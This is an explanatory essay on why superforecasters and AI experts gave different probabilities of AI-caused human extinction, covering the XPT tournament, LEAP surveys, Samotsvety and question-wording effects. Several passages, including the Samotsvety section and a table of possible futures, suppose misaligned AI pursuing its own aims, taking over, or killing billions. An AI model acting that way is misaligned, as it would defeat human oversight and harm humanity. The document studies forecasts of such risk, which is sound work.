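# Why superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI

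## Who are the two groups, and what were they asked?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much, even though they had four months to argue and could earn money by being persuasive.

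The worry is about AI systems far more capable than any that existed in 2022. Such a system might pursue aims that conflict with human ones and treat people as an obstacle, or somebody might use it to design a weapon such as a new pathogen. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that tournament participants argued about how fast AI would progress, whether developers could align it with human values, and whether people would keep deploying powerful systems. Those who were less worried expected progress to slow and regulation or caution to keep dangerous systems out of use.

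The gap between the two medians is 2.6 percentage points. The experts' 3% is one chance in 33, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is roughly one in 263. Multiplied by the eight billion people alive today, the experts' figure comes to about 240 million expected deaths and the superforecasters' to about 30 million. Both numbers are enormous, and the participants seem to have thought so too. When FRI asked how they would split an extra $10,000 among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The gap probably matters most for deciding how much to give up to reduce the risk. A policy that delayed AI for some years, along with whatever AI would have done for medicine or living standards, could look clearly worthwhile at 3% and hard to defend at 0.38%. Karger gave a more modest reason for collecting the numbers. He said that people in congressional hearings and policy workshops already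 assume the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly any of them state the figure they are starting from.

### Superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from a contest that the US intelligence community paid for. From 2011 to 2015, its research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, had five academic teams compete on the kind of geopolitical and economic questions that intelligence analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, to compete in it. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), the contest involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

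The Good Judgment Project won the tournament. Tetlock and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best methods for pooling forecasts were on the correct side of even odds 86.2% of the time. These methods beat the other teams by 40%, and they beat the simple average of forecasts from a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%.

The Good Judgment Project succeeded partly by selecting its best forecasters. After the first year, it put the top 2% into teams of their own, as the Association for Psychological Science recounts in *Superforecasters*. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that these forecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. Many could have been expected to do worse in the second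 year, since anyone who comes top out of thousands has probably had some luck. Across all the project's forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, according to the research group AI Impacts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*; luck alone would have produced a correlation near zero. The skill is therefore real, though some of it may come from the teams, whose members shared news and questioned one another more than other forecasters did.

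It is unclear how far ahead superforecasters' skill extends. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), the original questions had horizons of a few weeks to several months. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute credited superforecasters with accuracy only over short horizons, which in the XPT meant up to two years. A question about 2100 asked in 2022 has a horizon of 78 years. Typical subjects, such as the price of gold or the winner of a foreign election, are also not much like a technology that nobody has built yet. These differences don't show that superforecasters do badly on such long-range questions, because nobody has yet been able to test their accuracy on them.

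### Experts

FRI looked for experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and academic and corporate research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. The public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to answer some initial questions about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements.

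The 80 experts FRI selected included 32 AI experts, 12 experts on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. The other 15 were "general" experts, who study long-run threats to humanity but don't specialise in any one of those fields. There were 89 superforecasters. Everyone forecast the risk from AI, but the 3% figure is the median forecast of the AI experts alone, so it summarises the opinions of at most 32 people.

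"AI expert" is also a broad label, covering people with professional knowledge of AI or of its risks. Someone can be very good at training neural networks without having thought much about how a society might lose control of them, and vice versa. Many of the XPT's experts had thought about the risks a lot. Across all fields, 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. FRI warned that the people who signed up were not a representative sample of their fields. If people who were more worried about AI were also more likely to sign up, the 3% is too high as an estimate of what AI experts in general believed.

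### The tournament

The XPT had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams, with superforecasters in some teams and AI experts in others alongside nuclear, biological and climate experts. In the third stage, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) combined the teams so that experts and superforecasters worked together. In the last, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone had to answer the questions on extinction and catastrophe, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on matters such as the cost of the largest AI training run. FRI put the total number of questions at 172 in its later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

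At every stage participants explained their forecasts in writing, and Karger put the total at over five million words. Teams also wrote joint rationales setting out their members' main arguments for higher and lower figures. FRI offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. It rewarded these predictions, a method called reciprocal scoring, because nobody can grade a forecast about 2100 in time to pay for it.

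Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 3% and 0.38% estimates don't reflect reactions to it.

### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The organisers spent about six months on definitions. Karger found that earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from public annoyance to human extinction, and people who have different events in mind can argue even when they don't disagree.

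In the XPT, extinction means that AI either wipes out humanity or reduces the world's population below 5,000. With a population of eight billion, that would require the deaths of 99.99994% of people. A disaster that left a million survivors would not count, nor would a future in which AI systems ran the world but everyone survived. Several teams argued for low forecasts partly on the grounds that people live in the Sahara, on small islands and in forests with no contact with the outside world, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them all down.

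Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. At today's population that is over 800 million people, which is far short of extinction but, on most estimates, more than ten times the death toll of the Second World War.

"Existential catastrophe" usually means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so neither definition matches it, despite the tournament's name. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* helped prompt the XPT, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over roughly the next century. His figure is not directly comparable with the XPT medians because it covers a broader event and a longer period.

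The XPT also asked about extinction from any cause, and the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These are easy to mistake for the AI figures. Karger confused them himself late in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, after giving the correct numbers earlier.

### What the numbers mean

A median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 50%, their median is 3%, but their average is nearly 13%, mostly because of the person who said 50%. The median keeps a few very high answers from dominating the result, which is useful when some participants are nearly certain of extinction, but it hides how much the answers vary. A group in which nearly everyone says 3% can have the same median as one in which many say close to 0% and many say 20%. Because the AI experts' median was 3%, about half of them gave 3% or less, so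 some may have been closer to the typical superforecaster than to their more worried colleagues.

The percentages are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something. They can't be frequencies, because humanity can go extinct only once. Someone who says 3% is about as confident of extinction as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 970 white ones. For the median superforecaster, about four balls in a thousand would be red.

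Such probabilities would be of little use if no evidence could count against them. Forecasts of most one-off events, such as Greece leaving the eurozone, can be tested as part of a forecaster's record over many predictions. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 different events, about 20 of them should happen. If 60 do, the forecaster's 10% estimates are unreliable. Calibration is this match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen, and superforecasters are called that because of their record on many such one-off questions.

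Comparing forecasts with outcomes becomes a weaker check as the probabilities get smaller. Telling a true 3% from a true 0.38% takes many cases. Among a hundred independent events with a probability of 3% each, at least one would happen about 95% of the time; with 0.38% each, about a third of the time. Human extinction can happen only once. If humanity is still around in 2101, the people who said 3% will have given a 97% chance to what happened and the people who said 0.38% will have given it 99.62%, a difference too small to show which forecast was better. If humanity is gone, nobody will be left to compare them. Karger also pointed out that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. He said of rare events, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." Both medians could be badly off, possibly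 in the same direction.

### Possible explanations

Seven explanations for the gap are worth testing, and several could be true at once. If some of them are right, the gap would be partly a result of how it was measured. Others concern who the two groups are or how they reason.

The wording and format of a question may change the answer, because people handle very small probabilities badly and may respond differently to odds than to percentages. The payments may also have led people to give forecasts that differed from their real beliefs, because FRI could not score the 2100 answers against what actually happened.

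People who already fear AI may be more likely to work on its risks or to volunteer for a tournament about human extinction. Once in the field, they may also base their estimates on one another's, so fifty similar estimates could rest on the evidence behind two or three.

The disagreement may also come from how the two groups reason. AI experts may know things about the technology that justify a higher figure. The two sides may not have spent long enough on each other's arguments, or they may have read them mainly to find support for what they already thought, which is the explanation Karger and colleagues lean towards. Superforecasters may also rely heavily on base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened before. This works well on most questions, and it gives a low probability for anything that has never happened.

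## How large is the gap?

The XPT's participants forecast the danger from AI for three dates, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the date. The table gives the final medians from Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, which she wrote with FRI. Each superforecaster median is based on 88 people's forecasts. Of the 32 AI experts FRI had selected, 29 answered the extinction question and 30 answered the catastrophe question.

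| AI causes... | Superforecasters | AI experts | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 6 |

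### Percentage points and ratios

The gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts is about 130 times as wide for 2100 as for 2030 in percentage points, but the ratio between the forecasts falls from 200 to 8. Both groups give higher probabilities for later dates, since a forecast for 2100 includes everything that could happen by 2050, and this widens the gap in percentage points. The ratio falls because the superforecasters' probability rises by a larger factor. Their median is one in a million for 2030 and 0.38% for 2100, which is 3,800 times as high, while the experts' median rises from one in 5,000 to 3%, a factor of 150.

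The gap in percentage points is more useful than the ratio to a government deciding how much to spend on the problem, because it is proportional to the difference in expected deaths. The two medians differ by about 1.6 million expected deaths for 2030 and about 210 million for 2100, so the 200-fold disagreement about 2030 matters much less in practice than the eightfold one about 2100.

Ratios are more useful for working out how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, the odds of an event after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. A superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about eight to move from 0.38% (odds of about 1 to 262) to 3% (about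 1 to 32). Three independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if extinction is coming than if it isn't, would be enough. Moving from the superforecasters' median for 2030 to the experts' would take very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

The groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. They had fairly similar views on how often such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone. For 2100, the experts' median for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth of theirs. These shares are rough, because the person with the median forecast on one question may not have the median forecast on the other.

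Some of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI could fully replace human labour. In the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, and the median for the 21 AI experts in the comparison was 2%, about nine times as high. Assuming AGI by 2070, the medians rose to 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, a ratio of six. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, they were 3% and 7%, a ratio of a little over two.

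That big drop suggests that many superforecasters thought AI extinction might happen, but probably not this century. Their median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. Still, the groups were four percentage points apart on the 2200 question, further apart than they had been without the assumption. The follow-up question was also looser than the original, since it asked about "human extinction" without requiring that AI be the cause or setting a threshold of 5,000 survivors.

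### Disagreement inside each group

Estimates varied far more within each group than between the two groups' medians. Among superforecasters, the lowest non-zero probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in 100 billion, and the highest was around 100 billion times that, a spread of eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The medians differ by slightly less than one order of magnitude.

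Six superforecasters answered exactly zero. Taken literally, this means that no evidence could change their minds, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. They probably meant that the chance was too small to bother with, but that could mean one in a million or one in a trillion.

The AI experts were somewhat closer together. Two gave answers far below the rest, and the others ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 varied much more than those for the end of the century, spanning roughly ten orders of magnitude. One possible reason is that anyone who thinks extinction by 2030 is practically impossible has to choose among tiny numbers, and people have little feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

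After removing the zeros and the most extreme 5% of answers at each end, the forecasts for 2100 from everyone in the tournament, including the experts on other risks, ranged from about one in a million to about 37%. The answers of superforecasters and AI experts overlapped heavily. Some AI experts gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster, and some superforecasters gave a higher one than the median AI expert. A claim about every member of a group, such as "superforecasters don't understand AI", can't easily explain this much variation.

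### Medians, means and geometric means

With answers this scattered, the choice of average matters a lot. Besides the median and the ordinary mean, analysts often use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. This amounts to averaging the answers' orders of magnitude. If two people say 0.01% and 1%, the mean is about 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%.

All the participants' nonzero forecasts for 2100, pooled and converted into yearly risks of extinction from AI, have a median of 0.013%, a mean of 0.12% and a geometric mean of 0.005%. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean, so the choice of average makes a bigger difference than the choice between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'.

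The mean is very sensitive to a few high answers. In the first stage of the tournament, one superforecaster gave extinction by 2030 a 21.9% chance. In a group of 88, that answer alone raises the mean by about 0.25 percentage points, 2,500 times the superforecasters' final median and about twelve times the AI experts'. Comparing the two groups' means on that question would mostly compare the highest answers in each group.

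For 2100, comparing means instead of medians would probably make the gap look wider in percentage points. Leaving out the two very low answers, the AI experts' forecasts were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to nearly 100%. A perfectly even spread over that range would have a median of 3.2%, close to the real one, and a mean of about 14%. The superforecasters' mean would also be higher than their median, but half of them said 0.38% or less, so their mean could not easily rise by as much. The ratio between the groups could grow or shrink. One superforecaster at 90% would be enough to lift that group's mean above 1%.

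The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, since a single zero makes it zero. Six superforecasters answered zero, so the group's geometric mean is zero and the ratio between the groups is infinite. Replacing the zeros with a tiny number avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If the other 82 superforecasters had a geometric mean of 0.1%, counting the six zeros as one in a million would lower it to 0.06%, and counting them as one in a quadrillion would lower it to 0.015%. Dropping the zeros removes the most sceptical people from the comparison and so understates the gap.

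The median avoids both problems, since it stays the same whether the lowest forecaster says one in a million or zero. But a reader who thinks the most worried experts may be right has some reason to want a measure that reflects how high their estimates are.

### What 29 AI experts can establish

Even the median is uncertain with so few people. If the 29 AI experts were a random sample from a larger population of similar experts, a standard 95% range for that population's median would run from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. If the answers were spread evenly as described above, that range would be roughly 0.8% to 13%. The range calculated from the actual answers may be narrower, since people tend to choose round numbers.

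That whole range lies above 0.38%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the AI experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters. But 29 people are too few to show whether the typical expert of this kind would say 1%, 3% or 10%, so the eightfold ratio is just as uncertain. The calculation also assumes random sampling, but these experts volunteered for a tournament about existential risk.

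The medians change easily when only some of the participants are counted. Among the 21 AI experts in the post-tournament comparison, the median tournament forecast was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. Hadshar also gives medians for the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts. For extinction by 2100, these were 0.24% for the experts and 0.088% for the superforecasters, a ratio of less than three. But the expert figure comes from five people, so one or two different volunteers could have changed it substantially.

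### The gap in 2026

The XPT forecasts are now four years old. The closest thing to an update comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI began in 2025 to survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, using nearly the same definition as in the XPT.

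The overall expert medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a post that also gives the median forecast by AI models for 2100, which was 12.3%. The other two rows come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), in which experts had to assume a particular pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

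| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That difference is nearly as large as the sixfold gap between experts and superforecasters on the XPT's catastrophe question, so different expectations about the pace of AI could explain much of a gap that size. They could explain nearly all of it only if the superforecasters were almost certain of slow progress and the experts almost certain of rapid progress, which is more extreme than most people's views.

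The median expert also attributed a larger share of this century's total risk of catastrophe to AI under rapid AI progress (about two-thirds) than under slow progress (about 30%).

The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the survey doesn't give the superforecasters' median answers to the same question, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the groups has persisted. If the superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 were still 2.13%, the LEAP experts' 5% would be a little over twice as high. But there is no good reason to assume that the superforecasters' median stayed the same over four years in which AI advanced so much.

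Superforecasters have clearly changed their minds about AI progress. In LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For the superforecasters, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, whereas superforecasters in the XPT had said 13% by 2070. The definitions differ, and LEAP's is easier to meet because it covers only non-physical work, but it's hard to believe that this accounts for the whole change.

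The superforecasters also expected faster progress on a benchmark from METR, a group that tests AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete. Their median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, two years before the experts' median. If superforecasters still give much lower odds of catastrophe than experts do, it can no longer be because they think powerful AI is further away.

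Superforecasters might well still be more relaxed about the consequences. In the same survey, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. But the question did not cover mass deaths, and someone who expects a positive effect can still think a disaster is possible.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. In the ninth survey, respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The 2026 panel therefore shows no general reluctance among superforecasters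 to predict that AI will do serious harm, whatever kept their extinction estimates low in 2022.

This result doesn't show that the gap on catastrophe has closed, because 50 deaths are far fewer than 800 million. A forecaster can consistently think the smaller event is likely and the larger one very unlikely. One reason some LEAP participants gave is that early disasters would serve as warnings and lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. On that view, a high chance of a small disaster might even justify a lower estimate of a large one.

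The expert median fell from 12% in the XPT to 5% in LEAP, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI experts have become less worried. LEAP recruited a broader set of experts, which may explain some or all of the drop. The questions were also worded slightly differently, and LEAP's participants, unlike the XPT's, didn't spend months debating their answers in teams.

### Other forecasters with strong records

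Some good forecasters give higher estimates than the XPT superforecasters' medians. Samotsvety (2022), a small forecasting group that recruited most of its members for their records in public forecasting competitions, published its estimates in September 2022, while the XPT was still running. Its combined forecast was a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, in which AI systems pursuing aims their makers didn't intend would take power from humans. Eleven people contributed, a few of them superforecasters, and their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

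The question, unlike the XPT's, counted a takeover that most people survived. The forecasters also had to assume that no other catastrophe happened before anyone had built AI capable of a takeover. Both differences push the figure up.

They probably don't explain all of it. If the 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38% were both right, only about one takeover in 66 could end in human extinction. A forecaster might believe that, reasoning that an AI in charge of the world would have little reason to kill everyone, but it requires a lot of confidence about how such a system would behave. A separate Samotsvety forecast put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrives by 2070, with individual answers from 4% to 98%.

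Samotsvety's members had also prepared differently. Most had read or skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power threaten humanity's existence, and they had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. The member who wrote up the forecasts had expected the group to be very sceptical and was surprised when nearly everyone gave at least a 5% chance that humans would lose power to such systems by 2070.

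The group had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger. According to the write-up, the group leaned further toward the movement because some members had joined through social connections. As a check for bias, the write-up includes a separate result for the five forecasters who hadn't been highly involved in effective altruism before joining. Their combined estimate of a takeover was 14%, a little over half the full group's.

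Neither figure is strong evidence, because each combines so few forecasts. Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest, which left nine forecasts for the 25% and three for the 14%. The group took the geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the influence of very high answers compared with an ordinary mean but can't make up for the small sample. It also published no reasons with the numbers, so readers can't check which arguments persuaded its members.

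Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, fell between those of the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts. Hadshar lists a Metaculus estimate of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 10%. The second figure is nearly twice the superforecasters' and a third of the experts'. In its write-up, Samotsvety gives Metaculus little weight on AI because the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and because most people forecasting on AI there had probably done nothing comparable to reading Carlsmith's report.

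## How much do the answers depend on wording and format?

A forecast can depend on whether the question names a narrow event, such as extinction, or a broader one, such as permanent loss of control to AI, and on whether it asks for a percentage or for odds. It can also depend on any examples or other people's estimates included with the question, which tend to pull answers towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The most dramatic evidence comes from an experiment FRI ran on members of the public.

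### Percentages and odds

Alongside the XPT, FRI put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates recruited through the survey platform Prolific. When answering in percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

FRI then asked the same group again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and by a factor of 600,000 to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. In a world of eight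 billion people, the drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million for AI reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

The new answers also contradict some of the old ones. When answering in percentages, the median respondent had put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. That is 300 times the chance the group later gave for the whole period up to 2100, even though that period includes the years before 2030. The two sets of answers can't both reflect what respondents believed, and many respondents may have had no settled belief.

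It's unclear which change mattered more, because the Forecasting Research Institute switched to odds and added the examples at the same time. In the comments on its announcement of the results, one person mostly blamed the odds, arguing that people usually see odds for lotteries and percentages for elections, so 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, even though they are the same. Another commenter suspected the examples and proposed testing this with two groups. One group would see rare events with their probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny estimates, the examples would be responsible.

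A later trial suggests that answers depend at least somewhat on which examples the list includes. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that when FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one left. He wasn't sure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or only meant that the risk was very low.

Asking for percentages may distort answers in the opposite direction, because an empty box followed by a percent sign encourages people to enter a number between 1 and 99. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said it was maybe 15%.

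None of this shows whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth. FRI began a larger experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, to find out which ways of asking work best for rare events whose frequency is known. Karger had in mind examples like deaths from bee and wasp stings. He said in 2024 that some formats had produced more accurate answers than others, but that FRI had collected only a few hundred people's forecasts and the result might not hold up. Even a method that works well for bee stings might fail for extinction, because people have at least some vague experience of bee stings to draw on.

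### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

AI researchers' answers also change with the wording, though much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. All had recently published in leading AI venues, and they made up 15% of those contacted. In one part of the survey, participants each received one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

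| What is the probability of this outcome as a result of... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about losing control drew the highest answers even though it covers fewer scenarios. People could also use AI they fully control to cause extinction, for example by designing a pathogen, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. No researcher saw more than one version, so nobody directly contradicted themselves. But the 2022 edition of the survey had produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People often find a detailed story more believable than the bare event it leads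 to, and naming the cause may have had that effect here.

With a 100-year limit added to the question, the median answer was still 5% and the mean was less than two percentage points lower. The researchers who answered may have thought that nearly all the danger would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

Grace and colleagues also asked participants to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes (e.g. human extinction) was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This format may have lowered the highest answers, because every percentage point given to extremely bad outcomes had to come from another outcome.

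Researchers' forecasts of when such machines would exist also depended on wording. The combined forecast put a 50% chance 17 years away when the survey asked for the date matching that probability, but 34 years away when it asked for probabilities at fixed dates. Clearly, people who know a lot about AI are still subject to these effects. Still, a factor of two is tiny compared with the factor of 600,000 for the public, and no version of the survey asked for odds alongside a list of rare events.

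All three questions in the table include disempowerment, which the XPT's extinction question leaves out, so their medians aren't directly comparable with the XPT experts' 3%. A later FRI study, which brought together sceptics and people worried about AI, asked about extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". It defined collapse as the population staying below one million, or world output staying below $1 trillion a year (about a hundredth of its 2022 level), for at least a million years.

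Here is how four possible futures would count under the different definitions.

| What happens before 2100 | XPT extinction | XPT catastrophe | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suddenly kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and kills two billion people within five years, and the rest live on in a growing economy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
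| AI gradually takes permanent control without killing anyone | No | No | No | Yes |
| A pathogen designed with AI quickly leaves 500,000 survivors, and the population never recovers | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |

One critic of FRI's collapse definition thought it covered only about a quarter of the danger from an AI takeover. He expected the economy to grow very fast after a takeover and the AIs to keep some people alive, perhaps out of a little kindness or because killing them would gain nothing. Humanity would have lost control of its future, but neither the population nor the economy would have collapsed.

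FRI originally wanted something closer to Toby Ord's idea of existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent dystopia. But it struggled to write criteria for judging whether a dystopia was unrecoverable, and its worried advisers thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk.

A broader definition doesn't necessarily bring the two sides together. FRI asked the participants in that study how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the sceptics. The two groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on a still broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, but that question also had a later deadline.

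### A question that people misread

Even skilled forecasters can end up answering a different question from the one they were asked if the wording is poor. In an early LEAP survey, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. It then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and FRI initially reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

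*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asks for a share of people, which can be very different from the forecaster's own probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. On average, she should expect 26% of the panel to choose it (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%), which is also her best answer under the scoring method FRI used. Reporting 26% as her probability of rapid progress would make it 2.6 times her actual estimate.

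FRI corrected its report, but nobody can now tell which question each respondent had in mind. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question. FRI asked forecasters to predict the panel's vote because it can count votes and score the forecasts against them, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Asking for both the forecaster's own probability and the expected vote would have avoided the confusion. The mistake doesn't affect the LEAP experts' 5% estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, which came from a different question.

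The same essay objected that even the slow scenario described very capable AI. Someone who expected less progress would still have had to choose "slow", and the descriptions may have made fast progress seem more normal.

### Could wording explain the gap?

The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts answered identical questions in the same format, with definitions several pages long. If the wording had doubled everyone's estimates, the experts' median would still be eight times the superforecasters'. The wording could explain that ratio only if it affected one group more than the other.

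The percentage format might widen the gap between the two groups, because superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. An AI expert with less practice might write 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely", where a superforecaster would write 0.01%. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman co-wrote a study of how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded. He told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. But his example of a distinction worth making was between 5% and 2%, so his finding is weak evidence about probabilities like one in a thousand or one in a million.

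An FRI employee, giving a personal view in the discussion below the announcement, thought the format had probably affected AI experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. Asking for odds might lower the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, and both drops would still be smaller than the public's. The medians would then be about four in a million for superforecasters and three in a million for AI experts, and the gap would have disappeared. These numbers are invented, but Karger said in his 2024 interview that FRI had not yet tried the odds format on either group, so no experiment had ruled them out.

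Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would lower their estimates so much, because those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher figures. This is fairly weak evidence, since worry may have led those researchers to think about the risks, and someone can think hard about AI without learning to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

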